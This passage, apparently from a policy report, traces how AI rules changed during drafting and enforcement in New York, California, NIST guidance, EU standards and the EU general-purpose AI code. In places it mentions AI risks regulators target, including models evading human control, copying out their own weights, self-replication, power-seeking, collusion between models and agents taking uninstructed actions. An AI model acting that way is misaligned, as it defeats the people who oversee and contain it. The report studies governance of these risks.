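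Courts did little to correct this. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the same 90 rules.

Kimberly Krawiec found a similar pattern in finance when she studied how regulators wrote the Volcker Rule, the part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that restricts banks from trading for their own profit. The public sent regulators thousands of letters, most of them copies of a form letter, but banks, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for roughly nine in ten of the meetings that the agencies logged.

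Some evidence suggests that other groups can also influence rules. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes work by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially when a comment comes from a coalition of different kinds of organisation. The civil-rights groups, companies and researchers worried about catastrophe who backed a multi-purpose law together would probably have more influence if they also commented on it together, but by then they often want different things from it.

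None of these studies concerned AI. Air pollution rules resemble rules on catastrophic AI risk in one important way, since a few firms pay for them and a scattered public benefits. However, several organisations work full-time on catastrophic AI risk and write long technical comments, while the EPA seldom heard from an equivalent group on a rule about, say, solvent fumes.

### Why a change after a comment proves little

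A group can get most of what it requests from an agency without having any influence, because officials may have already planned to make those changes. Suppose officials could make 100 edits to a draft and have already decided on 30. A trade association with good lawyers guesses which way officials are leaning and requests 25 edits, 20 of which are among those 30. The agency then makes the 30 edits it had planned and no others. It has made 80% of the edits the association requested and only 13% of the rest, which makes the association look powerful even though its requests changed nothing.

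*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that lobbying groups may mobilise the public where they already expect to succeed, which would make the campaigns look more effective than they are.

The count can also be too low. A company that persuaded officials before the proposal has no changes left to request, so a study of comments would record no influence. When an edit does match a company's request, officials may have drafted a strict clause intending to drop it later. Another agency may have recommended the same edit, or two groups with opposite aims may both have wanted it.

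Better evidence of influence would be a final rule that copies unusual wording from one comment, or an explanation from officials of which comment changed their minds. It also helps to see which side won when groups asked for opposite things, although the officials might have preferred the winner's position all along.

### New York City's rule on hiring tools

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate software that screens job applicants. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, or pay civil penalties. The law covers tools whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection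 to define "substantially assist".

The department's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Under this rule, an employer who gives an algorithm's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 35% and references 25% needs an audit. An employer who weights all three equally doesn't, because the score no longer outweighs the other factors, although applicants with low scores may fare almost as badly. Most people would say that a score worth a third of the decision substantially assists it, so the department narrowed the statute. The rule is also hard for outsiders to check, because employers set the weights themselves and seldom publish them.

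Most of this definition was already in the department's first proposal, published in September 2022 before any formal comments on it. A revision that December narrowed it slightly by dropping tools that merely "modify" a human conclusion. In the final version of April 2023, the department widened a separate definition that determines which kinds of software count as machine learning or AI. A study that only compared drafts would find both narrowing and widening, but would miss the largest narrowing because it was already in the first proposal.

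Enforcement began in July 2023. In a study led from Cornell University, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such tool and others could decide that theirs fell outside the definition. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell these groups apart.

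A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential violations among the same 32, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The gap therefore can't come from a different sample, though some potential violations may turn out not to be actual violations.

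According to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those employers are the most likely to be breaking the law. The provision therefore became weaker twice, first through a published definition that anyone could read and object to, and then through poor checking that nobody had announced.

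### California's rules on automated decisions

California's voters created a privacy agency in 2020 and told it to write rules on automated decision-making, including people's right to opt out. The ballot measure did not define "automated decision-making". The agency began the formal process in November 2024 with a draft that covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially" helped to make them. The rules would have applied to a company that used a system's output as a key factor in a human decision. The draft also covered behavioural advertising and the training of some AI systems.

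The final version, which the board adopted in July 2025, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't cover a company if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other information and has the authority to decide differently. The agency also dropped the provisions on advertising and training. The news site CalMatters reported in May 2025 that agency staff expected the revisions to cut companies' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and to exempt about 90% of the businesses the earlier draft would have covered. Companies have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

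Business groups had asked for most of this in their comments, but others also wanted narrower rules. Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn against going too far, and a group of state legislators had already argued that it had no authority to regulate AI in general. Alastair Mactaggart, the businessman behind the 2020 ballot measure, sat on the agency's board and voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft too broad. Their opposition makes it hard to credit the change to the comments alone.

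It is also less clear than in New York that the agency departed from the law. The final rule is much narrower than the draft, but the draft was only the agency's first attempt at a definition that voters had left open. In both places, though, a company can escape the duty by giving a human a bigger part in the decision. An inspector would have to visit the office to find out whether that person reconsiders the output or approves it routinely.

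### Two drafts of NIST's guidance on misuse

Hiring tools and consumer profiling have almost nothing to do with mass-casualty harm. The guidance that the AI Safety Institute at NIST drafted for developers of "dual-use foundation models" is a better example of how comments affect content about catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that term for general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by helping novices make biological weapons. The guidance was always voluntary, so NIST did not have to go through full rulemaking, but it published drafts and asked for comments.

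NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended that companies first list the ways someone might misuse a planned model, such as a small group using it to make a pathogen. For each, they would estimate the harm and set an unacceptable level of risk. They would then test the model and release it only if the remaining risk was below that level. Six months later, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) replaced the second step. Companies would instead consider their tolerance for risk while matching suitable safeguards to each dangerous ability they expected the model to have.

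| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat | Match expected abilities to safeguards |
| Risk too high at release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| No safeguard is good enough | Perhaps don't develop the model at all | Perhaps delay development |
| Risk of theft too high | Adjust or halt development | Adjust or halt development |
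| Internal records | Share with independent people who can expose failings | Share with other companies "to advance the science of AI safety" |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Examples in the main text | Two long appendices |

The second draft is weaker on the points that would burden a company most. A company that followed the first draft would have had a written limit, set in advance, that outsiders could use to judge its decision to release a model. Under the second, it can defend a release by arguing that its safeguards are adequate, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. NIST's 2024 draft also told companies to rely on external experts who were independent of the developer, while the 2025 draft made independence one factor to consider.

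The second draft, from 2025, is much stronger on how to test models for weapons risks. Its appendix on chemical and biological misuse is 16 pages long, nearly the length of the first draft's main text. The appendix distinguishes between lone amateurs, trained scientists and organised violent groups, and sets out the obstacles a model might help each of them overcome. NIST also told companies to test a model during training as well as before release, and to get the best performance they could from it, since an attacker would do the same.

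### Who got what from NIST

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Industry groups asked for several of the changes that followed. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open models, asked NIST to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, and to give other companies in the supply chain a share of the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same two requests. NIST adopted both, and the AI Alliance later announced that the agency had accepted many of its recommendations.

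The commenters won less on marginal risk than it appears. NIST had already told companies in its first draft to compare a model's help with the alternatives available to an attacker, and its revision mainly named the idea and made it more prominent. The comments may not have caused even that change. The Chamber pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department had recommended the marginal-risk standard in a report published that July, so NIST could have been aligning its guidance with that report.

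Some researchers focused on catastrophic risk had also favoured relying less on fixed risk limits, so the loss of those limits was not clearly a win for industry. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued that nobody could yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to base a release decision on it. They suggested that companies rely more on thresholds of ability, which tests can measure more reliably. Under this approach, a company releases a model that can do a certain dangerous thing only with adequate safeguards in place.

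NIST's text is close to that but leaves out the firmest part. Schuett and colleagues wanted a rule that a company must satisfy before release, while NIST told companies whose risk was still too high to decide whether to modify or delay the release. Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers of the largest models to write a "safety case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. NIST partly adopted this idea by asking companies to justify why their safeguards were adequate. It seems to have kept the flexibility that both sides could accept, without the commitment that only one side wanted.

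In March 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) again asked NIST to tell companies to define unacceptable levels of risk before measuring anything. The advocacy group also welcomed several changes that it said matched its earlier advice. The AI Alliance and a safety group were both pleased with the same draft, so a group's claim that a change matches its advice is weak evidence that the group influenced it.

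The new appendices also have a rival explanation. In October 2024, between the two drafts, President Biden signed a national-security memorandum directing the institute to issue guidance on testing such models. NIST cited it in the second draft and added "national security" to the harms it wanted to prevent. Security officials had the authority and the motive to ask for more on weapons and hacking, regardless of the public comments. Neither the AI Alliance nor the Chamber had asked NIST to remove the words about cancelling a release.

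NIST was still working on the guidance in August 2025, according to an update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). The comparison therefore covers two drafts, and a final version could restore what the second one lost.

The executive order's definition included models that might evade human control, but both drafts omitted loss of control because NIST limited the guidance to deliberate misuse by people and excluded accidents. Officials had left it out from the beginning, so lobbying between July and January did not cause the omission. The Center for AI Policy asked for a companion document on the subject.

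In October 2026, NIST's testing body, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take "significant uninstructed actions" and so compromise the controls placed on them. Under these practices, companies should be able to shut down such activity, check that containment works before they resume, and notify the government. Security agencies evidently care about models that escape control when the problem looks like a cybersecurity incident. This suggests that groups worried about catastrophe can gain a good deal by describing their concern in the language of the people who run the agency.

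### The European standards committee

The European Union leaves much of the technical detail of its AI Act to private standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It writes standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. A separate code of practice sets out rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so the committee doesn't work on most of the Act's content relevant to catastrophic risks.

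Once the European Commission has approved an official standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company which follows it has met the matching requirements of the Act. A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Most companies will follow the standard, so whoever decides what it means to test a system "appropriately" will determine how most companies test their systems.

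National standards bodies send delegations to the committee and cast the votes, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Companies can join the national committees that choose the experts and settle each country's position, but they don't vote themselves. The EU also funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers and others. These organisations can attend and comment but not vote.

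A January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These figures probably understate the difference in influence. A large technology company can pay an engineer to work on standards all year, while a charity's representative may have to fit meetings around other work, and drafts tend to reflect the views of the people who attend and write them. But companies also disagree with one another, since a firm that sells audits wants stricter testing than one that has to buy them.

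The Commission can resist a weak standard. Its consultants compare drafts with the Act, and it can refuse to publish the reference that gives a standard its legal effect. If no adequate standard arrives, it can write common specifications itself. These powers are much less useful when time is short, because rejecting a late standard delays it further.

The Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and the committee missed that deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025 the two parent bodies adopted emergency measures that handed the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed the committee to publish a standard after its first successful vote, without the usual final vote. Fewer people would then have a chance to object, and a small organisation with one expert would find it harder to keep up.

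A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. A group that dislikes a duty can therefore gain from slow work on the standard, even if it loses every argument about the content. No one has shown that anybody stalled on purpose, and the work may have been slow because the committee had to get dozens of countries to agree on methods that barely existed.

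### The case for listening to industry

Companies have a serious argument for their large role. They build the systems, and officials who ignore them may demand something impossible. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, objected that NIST's first draft called for measuring misuse risk more than the science allowed. It proposed that NIST label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed. The AI Alliance made the same complaint, and noted that NIST had listed seven unsolved problems and then recommended practices that assumed they were solved.

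They were partly right. In the first draft, NIST told developers to monitor use of their models and to plan for restricting access after misuse. The developer of an open model can't do that in the usual way, because anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* observed that NIST had mostly written for developers of closed models at large technology companies. NIST did acknowledge the problem of open weights in places. But without comments from people who release open models, it might have asked them to do something they couldn't, or discouraged open release without making the case against it.

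The usual reply is that the companies with expertise also have an interest in the outcome. A company knows what a test costs, but it gains if officials think the cost is high, and officials often have no other source for the figure. In the EPA study, industry had about 84 contacts with the agency before a typical proposal, so even if every statement was true, staff would have learned far more about a rule's costs than about its benefits. Civil-society groups can supply good evidence too. In the federal AI consultations that Tran and colleagues studied, these groups cited more sources than businesses did in submissions of the same length. They lack inside knowledge of the systems, but an agency could get that by hiring engineers or running its own tests.

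The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the lack of reliable measurements. SIIA saw it as a reason to ask less of companies until the science improves. Someone worried about a pandemic would say that if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, its developer should leave more room for error. NIST accepted both positions in the second draft. It told companies to allow for the immaturity of their tests, and also to consider a larger margin of safety when a risk is severe or uncertain, though it did not specify how large.

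## How the EU code for general-purpose AI was drafted

The EU left the details for the most capable general-purpose models to a small group of independent experts instead of the standards committee. The experts finished a code of practice in July 2025. The AI Act is mostly about product safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Yet the experts kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control on their list of dangers in every draft but removed discrimination.

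### What the Act left open

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

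The definition therefore includes fundamental rights, but also the condition about advanced capabilities. Recital 110 lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk, along with help with weapons, cyberattacks and trouble keeping models under human control. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties.) A drafter could cite the recital to justify including discrimination in a list of systemic risks, or the article's definition to justify leaving it out.

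Article 55 sets out the duties but does not specify which dangers to test for or who should run the tests. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Act is a product-safety law, and such laws rely on technical standards for these details. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice, which can serve as a substitute until one exists.

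Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, though it isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models, in another way.

### Who held the pen

The AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. One group wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, which apply to general-purpose models of all sizes. The other three wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the group on assessing risk, Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake led the group on how companies organise their risk management.

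Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, is among the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. One of her vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers also advised NIST on its misuse guidance. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the AI Office selected all of them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Measured by who wrote the code, people focused on catastrophic risk had more influence here than in any of the rulemakings described above.

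The AI Office received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Commenters had only two weeks to respond to the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the comment period for the second ran over Christmas. The totals don't separate companies from charities, so they don't show which group was largest.

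Companies that build general-purpose models could do everything the other participants could, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place before any draft existed, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Early contact like this gave industry an advantage in the EPA's rules on air pollution. Here there was also a good reason for it, because the chairs expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter, and nobody else knew as much about how those companies tested their models. National governments and members of the European Parliament also had separate meetings.

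The chairs were due to finish the code by 2 May 2025 but published the final text on 10 July. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three earlier drafts, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The public saw no new draft between March and July, so nobody could comment publicly on the last changes before they were final.

### From six named risks to four

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). It also proposed outside testing, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The chairs described the first draft as light in detail, so a close comparison has to start with the second. The table below draws on the second draft, the European Commission's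 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Subject | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of human oversight; discrimination | The same, without discrimination | The same four as in March |
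| Discrimination | On the main list | On an optional list | Companies must consider it but may rule it out |
| Privacy | On a second list that companies must consider | On an optional list | Companies must consider it but may rule it out |
| Outside evaluation before release | Only if the company can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks expertise | For every systemic risk the company identifies, from November 2025, with exemptions | For every such risk, with exemptions and no grace period |
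| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Keeping incident records | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Only where necessary, and only in summary |

Two of the original six risks, automated AI research and discrimination, have no entry of their own in the final list. In the second draft, the chairs moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight, and it stayed there when they restored the name "loss of control". The final list no longer covers discrimination, which was moved to a weaker list.

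The rule on outside evaluation became stronger despite companies' objections. Some companies had told the chairs that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside assessment could be "unnecessary and onerous", and that it might turn into a requirement for approval before every release. In response, the chairs limited the rule to certain cases in the second draft. In the third, they extended it to every systemic risk a company identifies, but added a grace period and let companies reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets.

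Under the final text, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already on the market that meets certain conditions. It can also skip it if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company releasing a much more capable model than its last one should seldom qualify for the first exemption. The second will matter less as more evaluators enter the market.

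The incident reporting rules also became stronger, which benefited rights groups. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The second draft, however, had companies concentrate on incidents that are "more feasible to identify", and its examples covered deaths and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, but not breaches of rights. Participants objected, and in March the chairs removed the passage. They gave companies 15 days to report a breach of rights, compared with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for the theft or escape of a model's weights. The July text kept those deadlines.

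The duty to publish, by contrast, was weakened. In the third draft, the chairs acknowledged that companies commonly published such documents already, but made the duty conditional "to better align with the AI Act". Companies could withhold sensitive commercial information only if the harm from releasing it was disproportionate to the benefit for society. By July that test had been dropped, and companies may now remove material simply to protect sensitive commercial information.

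### The argument over discrimination

In March, the chairs briefly explained their reasons for shortening the list. They wrote that some of the risks they had considered were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the Act's own rules on AI systems (finished products such as a hiring tool, as opposed to the models inside them), EU data-protection law and the laws on large online platforms. They seem to be arguing that this sort of harm depends on how people use a model. For example, bias in a model can keep someone from getting a loan only if a lender uses the model to judge applications, and the lender knows more about that use than the model's developer does.

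The fullest reply is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. CDT argued that the Act explicitly lists discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks of these models, and that the chairs had moved those risks into an optional category by reading "high-impact capabilities" too narrowly. CDT also reviewed the other laws and found gaps in each.

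An ordinary writing assistant built on a biased model probably falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so those rules don't require its maker to check it for bias. A tool that scores loan applications is high-risk, but its maker must address only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving customers better information. CDT pointed out that redesigning the tool is unlikely to change the underlying model. The March draft also didn't require the model's developer to tell the toolmaker how it had checked its training data for bias.

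The other laws that the chairs mentioned have a narrower reach. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data-protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

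CDT was right that the chairs applied their reason unevenly. They removed discrimination because it was covered elsewhere in the Act, but in March they kept manipulation as one of the four risks, and defined it partly by reference to the Commission's guidelines on practices that the Act already prohibits. The chairs might have answered that manipulation depends more on a model's skill. They didn't make that argument in their note, however, and it rests on the wording about capabilities that CDT disputed.

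CDT overstated parts of its case. It complained that the chairs had left out environmental risks altogether, but they appear on the optional list. It also said the code had removed "all incentives" to account for rights, but companies still had to report breaches of rights as serious incidents. CDT's argument from international practice, that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats privacy as a systemic risk, is also weaker than it looks. That report uses "systemic" for the broad effects of widespread AI use, while the Act's definition adds the test about advanced capabilities.

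Some members of the European Parliament objected to the late removal of text on transparency and risk assessment, while industry groups called the final code burdensome. Both criticisms had some merit. The publication rules did become weaker between March and July, and a company that signs still takes on ten commitments and roughly 30 more detailed measures, plus several appendices on how to carry them out.

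### What the final text did for rights

The chairs restored some of what they had removed. The March draft required companies to look beyond the four named risks only "as appropriate". The July text requires every signatory to list other risks its model might pose, and to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. The signatory then uses the Act's definition to decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

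A model might give worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect. Under the July text, its developer has to consider discrimination, and then ask whether the problem is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. If much weaker models show the same bias, the developer can answer no to the first question and stop. It then does not need outside evaluators or a limit on how much bias is acceptable.

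A developer would have a harder time ruling out discrimination as a systemic risk if its model's bias grew with capability. CDT cited research suggesting that larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A developer that accepted the risk as systemic would have to analyse it, set criteria for an acceptable level and arrange outside evaluation, much as it does for weapons risks.

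A signatory must assess the four named risks, including loss of control, even if it thinks they are far-fetched, but it can dismiss discrimination with an argument about definitions. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, and the office could challenge a poor argument. The public may never see the reasoning, because companies publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

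Samwald and colleagues made some smaller additions on rights. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of systemic risk, and they noted in the definition of manipulation that it could undermine democracy and exploit people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. A rights group might later use these passages to argue for a broader reading of the code.

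### Why rights lost ground and catastrophe did not

The code fits poorly with the expectation that provisions against catastrophe disappear once a law passes. The chairs kept loss of control, which is about as far from ordinary product safety as anything in the law, although most of the Act concerned other things and the companies had private workshops with the drafters. They demoted a risk that already had many victims and whose inclusion was defended by well-organised groups.

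The chairs' expertise can explain why catastrophic risks stayed in the code, but not, by itself, why discrimination lasted for two drafts and then left the main list. Several chairs had worked on catastrophic risk, so the bureaucratic drift model predicts that those risks would survive. The code's list of things that could lead to a systemic risk also includes power-seeking, self-replication and collusion between models, which few civil servants would have thought of. However, the same chairs put discrimination on the main list in November and kept it there in December. Loss of control also came from a recital of the Act, which lawmakers had approved before the chairs were appointed.

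The wording about capabilities in Article 3(65), the legal definition of systemic risk, better explains why discrimination was the risk dropped from the list. People could use much weaker models to discriminate, while help with designing a weapon becomes more dangerous as models improve. In the second draft, the chairs had already described discrimination as arising from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, so it was the entry most exposed to a strict reading of the definition. The AI Office added a box to that draft saying that everyone must interpret systemic risk in the same way and that the list might belong in official guidelines instead, which suggests its staff were already worried about the legal definition.

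In their statement accompanying the final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote of "challenging legal constraints" and called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. They also wanted the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. They had written demanding rules for a handful of companies and worried that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Whatever the chairs thought about discrimination, a narrow definition helped keep the rules limited to that small group.

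But the Act's wording did not change between December and March, so someone must have chosen a stricter reading that the text did not require. The definition mentions reach, which gives some support to CDT's alternative view that a model's enormous reach can turn an old problem into a systemic one. The strict reading also has an odd result if it is applied to every risk. Once many ordinary models can help with a cyberattack, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though the danger has grown. The chairs avoided that result for their four risks by naming them.

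Companies had a clear motive to shorten the list. Each named risk brings its own tests, limits and outside evaluation, and a finding that a model discriminates illegally could help someone suing its developer. There is much less evidence that companies got discrimination removed from the list. In their note on the list, the chairs credited comments only with restoring the name "loss of control". In the same draft, the chairs also extended outside evaluation and kept loss of control, which is harder to test for than bias. Both decisions are hard to explain if companies were dictating the terms. Private workshops leave few records, so this doesn't prove that companies had no effect.

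Most plausibly, legal advice, and perhaps pressure from companies, gave the chairs a reason to shorten the list, and the definition made discrimination the easiest item to remove. The chairs' own priorities may also have made them less willing to fight to keep it than to keep loss of control. A record of the AI Office's legal advice between December and March would help settle this. If the office told the chairs that discrimination could not stay, their priorities mattered very little.

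### Whether the four risks kept their force

A risk can stay on a list while the duties behind it become too weak to matter. Several of the duties did become weaker between the drafts and the final text:

- In the second draft, companies were to define levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The chairs dropped this in March to leave companies more flexibility. Under the final text, each company sets its own levels and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.
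- The European Commission's third draft included a minimum level of security against theft, the third of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, and committed companies to reach higher levels in time. In July the chairs let each company define its own goal.
- A promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers was a separate commitment in March. It is now one of several examples of a healthy company culture.
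- In March, companies were to consider telling the AI Office if they put a powerful model into significant internal use without releasing it in the EU. The final text has no such measure.
- A company used to owe the AI Office a full report by the day of release. It may now send a shorter one and take up to 15 more business days over the rest, if the Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

The first change is probably the most important, because two companies may both follow the code and still make opposite decisions about the same risk. If their models give a novice the same amount of help with a known pathogen, one company could decide that the risk is unacceptable and withhold its model, while the other could decide that its filters are good enough and release it. NIST loosened its guidance on misuse in much the same way.

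The change on internal use is most directly relevant to loss of control. A model that its developer uses to write code or run experiments could cause trouble before any customer sees it. Under the final text, companies should start assessing risk during development and describe how they have used a model to build or oversee other models. But that description is part of a report on a model bound for the market, so the AI Office might never receive one for a model used only internally.

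The weaker security rule matters less than it seems. The code still requires protection against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, as well as against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. RAND's third security level was meant to stop roughly that kind of attacker. However, companies no longer promise to work towards the levels designed with hostile governments in mind.

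Other duties became stricter. In March the chairs had dropped a fixed six-month cycle for reassessing models, but by July they had restored a similar rule. A company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. Companies must give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's output from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on the company's summary. They must let some outside researchers study the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A company may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error.

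The final code has fewer fixed limits than the drafts but gives the AI Office more information. That is a reasonable exchange if the Office has enough staff to read the reports and dispute a company's judgement. The chairs had doubts about this. They called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and wrote that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development.

### The fate of each provision

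Implementation drift is measured against the enacted law, so it doesn't include cases where the chairs weakened their own proposals, just as it doesn't include the cuts made to SB 53 before it was signed. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, which it defines to include risks to fundamental rights, and the code can drift from that requirement. A RAND security level and public safety reports were never requirements of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied from 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The table shows what had happened to each provision by 2 August 2025, assuming signatories keep their promises.

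| Provision | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Operating | Every signatory must do it, though outsiders may see only a summary |
| Assessing discrimination and privacy as systemic risks | Narrowed | A company may rule them out under the capabilities test |
| Outside evaluation | Operating | It covers every systemic risk a company identifies, apart from the exemptions |
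| Reporting serious incidents | Operating | It has firm deadlines and includes breaches of rights |
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Operating in secret | The AI Office gets nearly everything and the public gets a summary where necessary |

The second verdict depends on which reading of the Act is correct. The code narrowed the law if CDT is right, but not if the chairs are right that the Act never counted a harm as a systemic risk unless it was specific to advanced capabilities. The recital's explicit mention of discrimination favours CDT, though not decisively, since a recital can't override an article. A court could settle the question, but it would need a case in which a company had ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk and someone had learned of it.

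## How government AI testing bodies changed their missions

The EU mostly leaves companies to test their own models, but the United States and Britain each have a public body that does some of the testing. No statute protects either body's mission. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their body's name in 2025. In 2026 the American body also lost two directors, its permission to publish test results and its central place in federal testing, though these changes don't show that it stopped testing.

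### The AI Safety Institute's first tasks

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a fairly broad purpose in March 2024, speaking about reducing the risks of models and about watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute also made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

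The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), signed by President Biden that October and known to officials as NSM-25, gives the clearest list of the institute's tasks. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks". "System autonomy" is the official term closest to loss of control. The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two models. These tests would check, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Where appropriate, they would also address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

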